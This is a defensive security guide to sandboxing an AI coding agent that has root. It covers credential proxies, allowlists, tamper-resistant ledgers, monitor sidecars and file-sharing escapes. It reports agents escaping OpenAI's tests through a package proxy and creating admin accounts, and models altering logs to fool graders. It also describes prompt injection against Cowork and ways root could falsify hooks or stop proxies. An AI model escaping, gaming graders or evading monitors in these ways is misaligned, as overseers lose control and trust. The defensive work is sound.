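Since Linux 3.8, a process without root can create a user namespace. Inside that namespace, it has every capability, even those the owner dropped from the work container. Although these capabilities don't apply outside the namespace, they let the process use kernel code that was previously open only to root, such as the code that mounts certain file systems and sets up networks. A flaw in that code could give the agent root on the virtual machine.

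Flaws have also come from the design of user namespaces. Linux file permissions can deny a group access that everyone else has. This restriction worked while only root could remove a process from its groups, but user namespaces let ordinary users do so too, and they could then gain access to files their groups were denied. The kernel developers fixed this in Linux 3.19 and backported the fix to many older versions.

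User namespaces do, however, have a good record of limiting the damage from mistakes elsewhere. Kubernetes (2025) reports that several flaws rated "high" or "critical" were not exploitable with user namespaces on, and points to demonstrations for two of them, CVE-2024-21626 and CVE-2022-0492. These examples show that mapping container root to an ordinary user is valuable, but they don't justify letting the agent create more namespaces.

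Docker's engine creates the work container's user namespace, and its default filter then stops the agent from creating others. For an agent that only installs packages and runs services, this combination gives most of the benefit with few drawbacks.

The stricter filter is more disruptive for some other jobs. A rootless engine won't start inside the work container, and neither will many small sandboxes, because they use new namespaces to isolate each command. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, relies on bubblewrap on Linux and gives commands their own network namespace. The owner may have to choose between the inner sandbox and the stricter filter.

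If the agent needs new namespaces, allowing them in a custom filter is safer than turning the filter off. Banning them can make the system less secure if it leads the owner to use privileged mode or share the daemon's socket, because either can give the agent control of the virtual machine without a kernel flaw. The safest option is to allow new namespaces only on a separate build machine, where a kernel flaw would expose no control services.

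### Sandlock, a sandbox that needs no root

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) avoids the dispute over user namespaces. It restricts individual commands on a developer's machine without needing root, a container image or a new namespace.

Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule it can decide in advance. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process restrict itself, limits which files the command can open and which network ports it can use. A system-call filter blocks other operations.

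Some decisions, such as whether a command may connect to a particular server, have to wait until the command is running. In these cases, the kernel pauses the command's system call and passes it to a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the command cannot substitute another address after the check. The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a job, for example by removing network access after the agent installs a library but before it runs the tests.

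Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a computer with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Small network message and reply | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

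The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so its result doesn't include the delay added by an allowlist of particular servers. With an allowlist, network calls go through the supervisor, which adds 35 microseconds to each, as the last row shows. That is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes, but it would add about 3.5 seconds to a test suite that exchanged 100,000 small messages with a database.

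Sandlock passed all ten of the developers' checks, which covered forbidden files, forbidden connections and limits on memory and processes. Python, Node and two common build and test tools also ran normally once they had access to their temporary directories. The checks confirm that the rules work as intended, but do not test them against deliberate attempts to break them.

Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later. Its rules about particular web pages work on encrypted connections only if the command trusts an extra certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests, which is adequate for a buggy program but weaker than a control group against a hostile one. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM for hostile code from many users.

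More importantly, Sandlock does not give the agent administrator rights, so the agent in the running example could run its tests under Sandlock but could not install its database library as a system package. If the developer gave the agent real root outside Sandlock to install the library, the agent could also stop the supervisor. Sandlock is therefore a good alternative to a container when someone else has already installed the software, but the mapped work container is better when the agent has to install it.

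## Keeping credentials, network rules and logs out of the agent's reach

The agent in the running example can now install its database library as root without having root over the virtual machine. But it still has to log in to the model API and the repository, and even a well-configured container can't protect a key stored inside it. The owner has to decide where to keep the keys, what the agent may do with them and where to store the log of its actions.

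### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, described earlier, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, which is a good reason not to leave these decisions to the model.

Claude usually resists malicious instructions much better than this. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5–6% of the time. The exercise may have used a different model, but it probably matters more that the user had pasted in the prompt, because Anthropic's defences are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants. Anthropic also says that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

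The 25 runs show that a defence based on the user's intent can fail almost every time if an attacker writes the user's request, although they tested only one prompt and don't show how often phishing works in general. The file rule would have stopped this theft by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's environment, and the network rule would have stopped it by blocking the outside address, without either rule depending on the model detecting anything wrong.

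### One request through a credential proxy

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that for each request from the microVM, the proxy on the laptop decides whether the destination matches a service it has a key for, which header to write and what value to put there. (A header is a labelled line at the start of a web request, and API keys usually travel in one.) When the agent in the running example calls the model API, the header changes along the way:

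| Stage | Where it happens | Value in the header |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent prepares the request | Virtual machine | The placeholder `proxy-managed` |
| The proxy checks the destination against the allowlist | Laptop | The placeholder |
| The proxy gets the key from the laptop's keychain and overwrites the header | Laptop | The real key |
| The API replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent | API provider, then laptop | The reply should not contain the key |
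| The proxy adds the destination to its log | Laptop | The log should leave this header out |

A proxy has to decrypt a request before it can overwrite a header. The programs in the virtual machine must therefore trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything they send to that service, including the developer's code. If the proxy logged whole requests, the key could also be stolen from the log.

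In a hands-on test that DZone published, a Docker sandbox on a Mac had no API keys in its environment, yet the agent's API calls were authenticated.

Some setups weaken this protection. Docker lets an extension package send the real login token into the sandbox. The real token also stays in the sandbox if the user logs in from inside it with a third-party agent that Docker's proxy doesn't support. On a Linux computer without a keychain, Docker stores the keys in a file protected only by file permissions. Any program running under the developer's account can read that file, including a local MCP tool the agent is allowed to call.

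Abdollahi and colleagues warn that an approved service may also leak a credential in its response, for example by repeating the request's headers. Docker has an experimental option that replaces the placeholder with the real credential wherever it appears in a request, including the body. This probably makes such leaks more likely, because many services store the body of a request and display it later. Docker recommends its standard method, which puts the credential only in the header, whenever a service supports it.

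Hiding a credential from the agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. Docker's built-in GitHub service adds the developer's token to requests to six domains, including one for sharing snippets of text. Docker also suggests a command that supplies the token from the developer's own GitHub login, and that token may give access to every repository the developer can change. For the agent in the running example, a token that works only for the one repository would be better.

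Replacing a key on the laptop may not cut off a running agent either. Docker applies a change to a shared key only when it creates a new sandbox. It also caches keys from a password manager for 55 minutes by default. A developer who suspects misuse should revoke the key with the provider, which works regardless of what the proxy has stored.

### Session tokens and forwarded SSH agents

Some designs give the agent a real credential but limit how long it works, as Anthropic does with the session tokens in Cowork's cloud sandboxes. An agent with root can copy such a token and may be able to use it from another computer. The token's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime, because an hour is long enough to delete a repository if the token allows it.

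Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the sandbox in the cloud version of Claude Code logs in to a proxy with a limited session credential. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request. It can check, for example, that the agent is pushing to the right branch (a separate line of changes within a repository). The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass, so someone who stole the session credential could do only what the proxy allows.

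Anthropic's proxy still blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but the repository's GitHub rules now determine which branches a session can update. Root access to the VM doesn't let the agent change those rules. However, the agent can bypass them if the user's GitHub access allows it, so a repository's administrator gets less protection than an ordinary contributor.

A forwarded SSH agent lets the VM use a key without revealing it. It can sign commits (saved sets of code changes) as well as authenticate logins, so someone with root on the VM could sign a commit in the developer's name, and the signature would remain valid after the developer turned forwarding off. Docker's network policy still limits which servers the AI agent can reach, but SSH encrypts the traffic, including the repository name, so a proxy that just forwards the connection cannot restrict it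 to one repository.

| Method | What VM root can copy | What VM root can do | How the developer ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential proxy on the laptop | The placeholder | Send any request that the proxy approves | Stop the proxy or the virtual machine |
| Session token | The token | Use all of the token's powers, possibly from elsewhere | Revoke the token or wait for it to expire |
| Forwarded SSH agent | Signatures, but not the key | Log in to any allowed server that accepts the key, and sign commits | Turn forwarding off, although old signatures stay valid |

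A proxy is the best choice for long-lived keys such as the one for the model API. A session token is reasonable if the service can restrict it to the job. If the agent must use SSH, the developer should load a separate key that works for only one repository.

### Why an allowlist grants every function of a service

An allowlist entry for a domain covers every function on that domain and every account the agent can log in to there. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the file with the hidden instructions also contained an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used that key to upload the user's files.

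Anthropic could not take its API off the allowlist, because Cowork needs it. When a job depends on a service in this way, the owner has to restrict what the agent can do there instead. The four destinations in the running example all permit more than the job requires:

| Destination | What the job needs | What a plain entry may also permit | Narrower rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package server | Downloading packages | Uploading files or changing the server's settings | Allow downloads only |
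| Image registry | Downloading the base image | Uploading an image that contains private files | Allow downloads only, with no login unless the image is private |
| Model API | Sending prompts and receiving replies | Uploading files to another account | Allow the prompt function only, with the developer's key |
| Repository server | Pushing to one branch | Changing other repositories or publishing text | Check each push and use a token for one repository |

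These rules work only if the proxy can read the requests. GitHub's firewall does not decrypt traffic, so it could not distinguish a prompt from a file upload. Even under a download-only rule, a program can leak some data by putting it in the address it requests. The proxy can reduce this by limiting address length or accepting only the names of known packages.

### What VM root could do to Anthropic's fix

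The proxy that Anthropic added inside Cowork's virtual machine would reject the attacker's key, because it accepts only the machine's own session token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address.

This is a good fix for the attack that prompted it, which relied on hidden instructions and did not need root, but it is much weaker against an agent with root on the virtual machine. Such an agent could stop the proxy or change the network settings that direct traffic to it. If the laptop then allowed the virtual machine to contact the API directly, the attacker's key would work again. A filter on the laptop that checked only the domain would not help, because legitimate and malicious uploads go to the same domain.

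An attacker with root on the VM could also copy the session token, but it would be less useful to them because files uploaded with it should go to the user's account, not the attacker's.

Moving the check to the laptop, as suggested earlier, would put it out of reach of root on the VM. Another solution is to overwrite the header, as Docker does. If the agent put an attacker's key in that header, the proxy would replace it with the developer's key, and the files would stay in the developer's account.

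However, Docker's transparent proxy, which handles programs that ignore the proxy settings, does not add credentials, so an attacker's key would pass through it unchanged. To prevent this, the transparent proxy would have to refuse connections to any service whose key the main proxy manages.

### Services that the agent can reach need hardening too

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a package proxy on their allowlist. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company had installed the proxy so that test containers would not contact public package servers directly. But the proxy was connected to the internet, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. When agents took over the proxy, they could use its internet connection.

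OpenAI's report also contains some evidence for keeping the network rule outside the virtual machine. After one agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent got past them only by going through the package proxy.

OpenAI had discovered an earlier takeover of the proxy on July 5. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed its security tests on July 7, and within days agents found a different, previously unknown flaw. Fixing the known flaws was necessary but could not make the proxy safe, because the proxy still had internet access.

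GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an allowlist gives the agent the reach of any service it can take over. GitLab, which makes software for developers, recommends four precautions:

- **Block unused functions.** A program that downloads packages has no reason to use the proxy's administrative functions or renew its login tokens.
- **Limit the proxy's own connections.** It should be able to contact only the package servers it serves.
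- **Watch for unusual traffic.** Package downloads are normally short and repetitive, so long connections, large uploads and repeated requests for missing packages are suspicious.
- **Protect the service as if it were on the public internet.** Anyone who takes over the agent's environment can attack it.

The second precaution is the most valuable because it limits the damage from a flaw nobody has discovered. OpenAI has adopted a similar approach. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services agents can reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.

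A credential proxy needs the same care, because it holds keys and reads requests from an untrusted agent. On the developer's laptop, it should run under its own account and accept no administrative commands from the virtual machine. A separate firewall should limit its connections to the four approved destinations. If several agents use the proxy, each should have its own login, so the developer can cut off one without stopping the others and tell from the log which agent sent a request.

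### Keeping records at each boundary

Each boundary between the agent and a remote service is a good place to keep a record, because different events are visible there:

| Where the record begins | What it can show | Who could falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent program in the container | Prompts, commands and their output | Container root |
| Log writer in the virtual machine | Processes started and files opened | VM root |
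| Proxy on the laptop | Destinations, functions used and amounts of data | Root on the laptop |
| Remote service | Pushes, uploads and the account that made them | The service's operator |

The developer needs both the logs kept inside the VM, which are more detailed, and those kept outside it, which are harder to falsify. If a process with root access to the VM deletes the record of a command that made a network request, the proxy's log will still contain an entry for the request, and comparing the two logs may reveal the deletion.

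OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to convince an automated grader that they had not cheated. It observed attempts to manipulate the record of the models' tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors received. This is encouraging, although OpenAI could only count the attempts it detected.

An accurate log can still fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that if a malicious tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized API call. In the Cowork case, a log of domains would not have revealed the upload, since every entry would have been `api.anthropic.com`. The proxy should also record the API function called, the amount of data sent and a fingerprint of the key (a short code that identifies the key without revealing it). An unfamiliar fingerprint would have shown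 that the upload was going to another account.

The program that receives log entries outside the virtual machine should accept new ones but offer no way to change or delete old ones. Entries also have to arrive immediately, because if administrators collect logs from the machine once an hour, an agent that gains VM root has up to an hour to rewrite them.

### Airlock's ledger and its gap of a few seconds

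Airlock, which runs its control services in a second virtual machine, also protects its records against a takeover of that machine. The agent ledger, a program on the second machine, records the policies in force, outgoing connections, name lookups, and decisions about files. It combines many reads or writes of the same open file into one record to save space.

Each record includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. Every two seconds by default, the ledger computes one hash for all the new records and sends it to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The service returns a signed receipt.

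If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM and changes an old record, the record will no longer match the hash that Microsoft's service stored. If the attacker deletes the local records instead, some of their contents survive, because each entry also includes as many of the records as fit in 8 kilobytes. It includes only a count of the rest, so a busy two seconds may leave an incomplete record, but an investigator can see that something is missing.

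The attacker could hide activity from the last few seconds before the takeover if the ledger had not yet sent those records. This gap covers file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups, but not new HTTPS connections, the encrypted kind that most websites and APIs use. Airlock opens each HTTPS connection only after Microsoft's service has stored its record. Abdollahi and colleagues treat connections differently because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine.

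Waiting for the record added an average of 259 milliseconds to each connection. Each test task opened about 15 such connections, so the delay came to 3.8 seconds per task. Recording file accesses added only 0.07 seconds. The average task took 95.0 seconds with the ledger and 91.4 seconds without it, an increase of 4%. A slowdown this small is worth accepting for a record that survives the loss of both virtual machines, at least for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

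The ledger also writes a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

The ledger records where an HTTPS connection went but not what the agent sent, so it would not have distinguished the Cowork upload from normal use. It also depends on an outside service from Microsoft, and the agent could not open new HTTPS connections if that service were unavailable.

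A developer without Arm's confidential computing hardware can still copy the main idea by having the proxy on the laptop send its records to an append-only service elsewhere and wait for a receipt before opening a connection. The developer would lose Airlock's proof of which software wrote the records, but an attacker who took over the laptop could not change records already sent.

### Running a monitor in its own container

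A monitor that checks the agent's actions needs the same separation as a log writer. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, makes Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. Watcher receives information through hooks, small programs that the coding agent runs at certain moments, such as before a command.

In Watcher's standard container example, the monitor and the agent run under the same user account. Apollo Research's *Hardening dev containers* warns that a process in the agent's workspace could then stop Watcher, edit the hooks or read Watcher's credentials. Apollo intends this example for cooperative use and advises against treating it as a security boundary.

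For an untrusted workspace, Apollo suggests running Watcher in a separate container, known as a sidecar, with its own login and storage. The hooks should belong to root and be part of the container's image, and the agent program should refuse to run any others. The workspace should communicate with Watcher through a connection that accepts only known types of event. Apollo warns that the program handling this connection needs its own checks and resource limits because it reads untrusted input.

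Apollo's advice to have root own the hooks assumes that the agent doesn't have root, since Apollo also recommends removing `sudo` from the workspace. In the running example, an agent with root in the container could replace the hooks and send Watcher false events. It could not reach Watcher's credentials or stop Watcher, as long as the sidecar is outside the agent's boundary. The owner should therefore use Watcher's reports alongside the proxy's log, which does not depend on the hooks.

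Apollo acknowledges that the sidecar still depends on the shared kernel. On a laptop, the developer could run Watcher outside the virtual machine and send it the events through a similarly narrow connection, which would also protect it from root inside the virtual machine.

The owner also has to decide whether the agent may continue if Watcher stops working. Blocking the agent keeps it from acting unmonitored, but every fault in Watcher then interrupts the developer's work. It makes sense to block actions that are hard to reverse, such as pushing code, and let the agent continue reading files and running tests.

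### What the laptop's security software cannot see

Endpoint detection software on the laptop cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or, according to Anthropic, in cloud sessions. An attack that the software would detect on the laptop may therefore go unnoticed. Administrators can collect event logs to help with an investigation, but the logs do not replace software that can block a malicious program as it starts.

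A company could install a second copy of its security software inside the virtual machine. This copy would detect many ordinary problems, but the VM's root user could disable it or falsify its reports. The company should have it report frequently to a server outside the VM and raise an alarm if the reports suddenly stop. If the copy fails, the proxy on the laptop can still monitor network traffic.

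The loss of visibility is a real drawback, but it isn't a good reason to give up the virtual machine when the agent has root. Without the virtual machine, the agent would have root on the laptop and could switch off the security software there too.

### Stopping the agent

Pressing "stop" in the agent's own window is fine for ordinary use, but it sends a request to software that the agent may control. In an emergency, the developer should stop the whole virtual machine from the laptop.

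OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not act early enough. On June 27, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the package proxy. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The misuse continued until the proxy failed on July 4.

OpenAI uses monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something suspicious. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after learning what to look for.

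Stopping the agent's machine doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that its models had created. For the developer in the running example, a full stop has four steps:

1. Stop the virtual machine from the laptop, which ends its processes and connections.
2. Revoke the API key, the repository token and any session tokens with the services that issued them.
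3. Copy the virtual machine's disk and the logs before deleting anything, because the disk may contain the only record of the agent's commands.
4. Check the repository for changes, new access keys and automated jobs that could continue without the agent.

If the agent works overnight, the laptop should also be able to stop it automatically, for example with a small program that stops the virtual machine when regular log entries cease or the agent exceeds a spending limit. A false alarm would waste a few hours of work, which is usually much less harmful than a night of unsupervised access to the repository.

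## Sharing files with the agent

A hypervisor keeps the virtual machine's disk separate from the laptop's, but the agent needs the project's files, so a mount gives the virtual machine access to them. When a program in the virtual machine opens a shared file, the request goes to a file-sharing program on the laptop, which opens the real file and returns its contents. Writes go through the same program. In crosvm, a program for running virtual machines, a file added to the shared directory on either side appears on the other.

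An agent can therefore change shared files without escaping the VM. The developer limits the risk by choosing which directory to share and what the agent may do there, and these limits must hold even if the agent has root access in the VM.

### Five ways to share a project

| Choice | What the agent can read | What it can damage on the laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mount | Only what it downloads or someone copies in | Nothing directly |
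| Private copy | The copy, and sometimes the original | Nothing until the developer brings the changes back |
| Read-only mount | Everything in the directory | Nothing, though it can leak what it reads |
| Read-write mount without deletion | Everything in the directory | The contents of existing files, and it can add harmful new ones |
| Read-write mount | Everything in the directory | As above, and it can delete files |

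In direct mode, Docker Sandboxes mounts a directory read-write, and the command that starts an agent does this with the current directory by default. In clone mode, Docker mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private clone to work on. A mountless sandbox shares no project directory. For Cowork, Anthropic offers read-only access, read-write access, and read-write access without permission to delete.

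Preventing deletion is useful in an office, where an agent might remove the wrong documents while tidying up. It protects less against deliberate damage, because a program that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it. A backup outside the shared directory protects against both accidental deletion and deliberate damage.

A read-only mount doesn't keep files secret, as GitHub's mount of its runner's disk showed. The same is true of Docker's clone mode. The agent's clone should contain only committed files, but the read-only mount of the project directory probably also exposes anything else there, such as a settings file with a database password. The developer should move such files out of the directory before starting the agent.

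### SharedRoot and the hidden disk

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI connected only one folder to a local Cowork session on a Mac but reached files throughout the Mac from that session, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026). They called the problem SharedRoot.

The researchers reported that Cowork had shared the Mac's entire disk, with write access, with its virtual machine and had hidden this mount from every account in the virtual machine except root. Cowork ran each session's commands under an ordinary account, which could see only the connected folders.

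The file-sharing program on the Mac ran as the logged-in user, so root in the VM did not gain administrator rights on the Mac. Root could still read and change any file that user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic kept Claude's own credentials in the Mac's keychain, but this would not have protected keys the user had stored in ordinary files.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that, apart from the chosen workspace and the `.claude` folder, "nothing else on the host is visible". If the researchers are right, the statement was true for the session's ordinary account but not for VM root. Anthropic may also have changed the design between the version it described and the version the researchers tested.

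A limit on shared folders can be one of the two Cowork protections that survive root access in the virtual machine only if the Mac enforces it. In the design the researchers described, the virtual machine's own kernel hid the rest of the disk, and root can override that kernel's file permissions. The user's files could therefore be exposed even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

### Whether Anthropic fixed local sessions

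News reports conflict on whether Anthropic fixed the problem, sometimes within the same article. The Hacker News wrote that SharedRoot affected about 500,000 Mac users, by Accomplish AI's estimate, before it was "patched", but also that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix and that people who ran Cowork locally were still exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* also described the issue as "addressed" but local users as exposed.

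"Patched" most likely refers to Cowork's move to the cloud, after which new sessions no longer ran in the Mac's virtual machine by default. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* states more plainly that Anthropic released no specific patch and that local users needed extra protection.

According to Techzine, a patch for the kernel flaw that the researchers used appeared in mid-June, but it protects a virtual machine only once the machine runs the updated kernel. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) therefore advises administrators to check the kernel inside Cowork's virtual machine rather than rely on the application's version number. Updating the kernel would close one route to root access in the virtual machine, but the next kernel flaw could open another while the disk remained shared.

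None of these reports shows that Anthropic narrowed the share, so it is safer to treat local sessions as unfixed. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks outside the researchers' own test, and the researchers did not establish whether the method worked on Windows.

SOCRadar calls the broad mount the most consequential condition in the chain. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, the same kernel flaw would have exposed only that folder. Anthropic's response is understandable if the only question is who was responsible for the kernel flaw, but the broad mount was part of Cowork's design.

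Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, later wrote in an October post that the old version mapped in only the data that users had added to a session (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). He did not mention root, so his statement does not settle the matter. He said the move to the cloud was a response to complaints about disk space, battery life and work that stopped when the laptop closed.

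The new design removes this particular danger, because even root in the cloud virtual machine can get the user's files only through the desktop app.

### Enforcing the limit on the host

SharedRoot suggests that the developer should share only the project directory and enforce this limit on the host. If the host's file-sharing program serves only that directory, a request for any other file should fail, whichever account in the virtual machine makes it. Hiding other directories inside the virtual machine is still useful against an agent without root, but the developer should not rely on it.

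Accomplish AI recommended limiting the share to the connected folders or, failing that, making it read-only. Limiting the share is much better, because an agent with VM root could still copy every key from a read-only mount of the whole disk.

The rule also applies to whether a share is read-only or writable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that left the laptop's side of the share writable when certain mounts were read-only inside the virtual machine. Code in the sandbox could therefore change a directory that its owner had attached as read-only, even without root. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

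Companies can also use Anthropic's allowlist on managed computers to restrict which folders employees may connect. Anthropic recommends listing particular work folders rather than the home folder, which contains SSH keys and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. The allowlist prevents careless choices by users, but it would not have stopped SharedRoot if Cowork shared the whole disk regardless of which folders the user connected.

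### Why programs must resolve links first

Even a correctly chosen folder can contain symbolic links that lead outside it. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or directory, and a program that opens the link normally opens that file or directory instead.

Suppose the laptop allows access only to paths that begin with `/home/dana/project`. The project contains a link called `notes` that points to `/home/dana/.ssh`. The path `/home/dana/project/notes/id_ed25519` has the required beginning, so a check of the text would approve it, but the laptop would then open Dana's private key. To prevent this, a program has to resolve the path by following every link in it, and then check the result. Anthropic's folder allowlist resolves paths before checking them.

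The agent can create a dangerous link even if it can't follow the link itself. For example, a link may point to `/home/dana/.ssh`, which may not exist inside the virtual machine but does exist on the laptop. The harm occurs when a program on the laptop follows the link.

Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes such a flaw. Claude Code's sandbox let commands create links to places outside the workspace. Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox and followed those links when it wrote files. Local Cowork sessions need protection against this too, because their shell runs in the virtual machine but their file tools run on the laptop.

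If the laptop checks a path and later looks it up again, the agent may have changed a link in between. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes several in which programs on the laptop followed links or reused paths that a sandbox could change. The most serious could let a malicious sandbox read or modify files elsewhere on a Mac.

A safer program opens the file once, checks the open file and keeps using it. Sandlock's supervisor does much the same with network addresses, checking a copy of the address and then using that copy to connect.

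Hard links are harder to handle because each is another name for the same file, with no other path to resolve. Docker warns that if a file in the project is a hard link to a file outside it, an agent in direct mode can read and change that file despite Docker's file access policies. Some package managers create hard links to save disk space, so an agent that edits a library in one project could change it in others. Clone mode prevents this because the agent cannot write to the original directory.

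### Files that the laptop's programs trust

An agent confined to the project directory can still affect the rest of the laptop if a program on the laptop runs code the agent wrote. The program runs outside the virtual machine with the developer's permissions, so the agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor.

Some of these files run only when the developer asks, but others run as a side effect of ordinary work:

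| File | What may run it |
| --- | --- |
| Git hook, a script attached to an event such as a commit | Git, when that event occurs |
| Editor settings and tasks | The code editor, sometimes on opening the project |
| `Makefile` or `package.json` scripts | Build tools and package managers |
| Settings and instructions for AI agents | A coding agent that runs on the laptop |
| Automation files, such as those for GitHub Actions | The repository's server, after a push |
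| Shared skills | An agent in another sandbox |

Git hooks are easy to miss because Git keeps them in the `.git` directory, and Docker points out that they don't appear in `git diff`. The same directory holds Git's configuration file, which can name programs for Git to run. Before version 0.50.0, Docker Sandboxes ran some Git commands on the laptop without disabling those settings, according to stack.watch. An agent that had changed the configuration in direct mode could have caused its own program to run on the laptop later.

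In July 2026, the security company Pillar drew attention to sandbox escapes in which a program on the host reads a coding agent's output (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

Asking developers whether they trust a folder helps only if the agent asks before running anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files too early. In the most direct case, someone could put a hook in a repository's settings that Claude Code would run at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits until the developer has agreed before it reads or runs such settings.

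NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* has a stricter rule. An agent needs approval to write outside its workspace and cannot write to agent configuration files at all, even inside the workspace. The user cannot approve exceptions for these files and has to edit them by hand. NVIDIA's reason is that hooks and the commands that start local tools often run outside the sandbox. A harmful hook in a shared repository could also affect everyone who clones it.

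The rule has to cover files that do not exist yet, so a fixed list of existing files is a poor basis for protection. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.2. The sandbox failed to protect a settings file if it was missing at startup, even though its parent directory was writable.

NVIDIA's rule is sensible for settings that a coding agent rarely needs to change. It cannot cover every file that might run, because adding a library often means editing `package.json`, and building an application may mean editing its `Makefile`. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce its rules, and if the agent has root in the VM, the laptop's operating system has to do this. A private copy is usually simpler because the agent can write any file there, and the laptop's programs don't read the copy until the developer has reviewed it.

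An agent with read-only access to the shared skills store may still use a script that another agent has altered. Changing the store's access mode does not affect existing Docker sandboxes until the developer recreates them. For a project with sensitive credentials, it is better to leave the store out.

### Reviewing the agent's changes

The agent in the running example doesn't need to write to the developer's project directory, because it pushes its finished code to the repository. The simplest choice is not to mount the directory at all. The agent downloads the project through the credential proxy, works on its own copy and pushes to one branch. If the developer has recent work that isn't on the server yet, it is more convenient to give the agent a private copy of the directory, for example with Docker's clone mode.

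In clone mode, Docker adds the agent's copy to the developer's repository as a Git remote, which is a named place from which to fetch commits. If the sandbox is called `webapp`, the agent's branch is `feature` and the developer's is `main`, the review can begin on the laptop with these commands:

```bash
git fetch sandbox-webapp
git diff --summary main...sandbox-webapp/feature
git diff main...sandbox-webapp/feature
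```

The first command downloads the agent's commits without changing the developer's working files or copying the agent's Git hooks or configuration. The second lists files that the agent has added or deleted, and marks new symbolic links with the mode `120000`. The third shows the changes themselves.

The developer should then take these steps in order:

1. Read any changes to the build scripts, editor settings, automation files and agent instructions before the rest of the code.
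2. Run the tests in the sandbox or another virtual machine, because they execute the agent's code.
3. Merge the branch after reviewing it, and only then open or build the new version on the laptop.
4. Rebuild the container image from the reviewed code. The image that the agent built may contain files that are not in the repository.

Deleting the sandbox also deletes the agent's copy and removes the remote, so the developer should fetch any useful work first.

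Reviewing the agent's changes on the laptop does not prevent a push from starting automated jobs on the repository's server, and those jobs may have access to passwords or permission to publish software. The developer should configure the server to wait for approval before running jobs from the agent's branch, or to run them without secrets.

Direct mode is still reasonable for a short task in which the developer wants to watch each edit appear. But the developer then has to start the review before running any Git command, because Git reads the configuration file that the agent could have changed. The developer should copy `.git/config` and `.git/hooks` before the session, then compare the copies with the current versions using an ordinary file-comparison tool. Many editors run Git automatically when a project is open, so the developer should close the editor before the agent starts.

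## Testing the separation

Once everything is configured, the developer should check that the separation works. The developer learns more by giving a skilled person or a capable model root at the start and checking which controls still hold than by asking them to break out without it. If a tester without root fails to break out, the developer learns only that this tester found no way out in the time available.

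This kind of test needs no exploit, and neither did most of this year's incidents. In most of the cases that the Coalition for Secure AI reviewed, the agent used network access that someone had provided deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet during tests that Irregular, an outside security company, had meant to keep offline. Trying to open a connection before the tests began might have revealed the mistake.

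### Turning each rule into a statement

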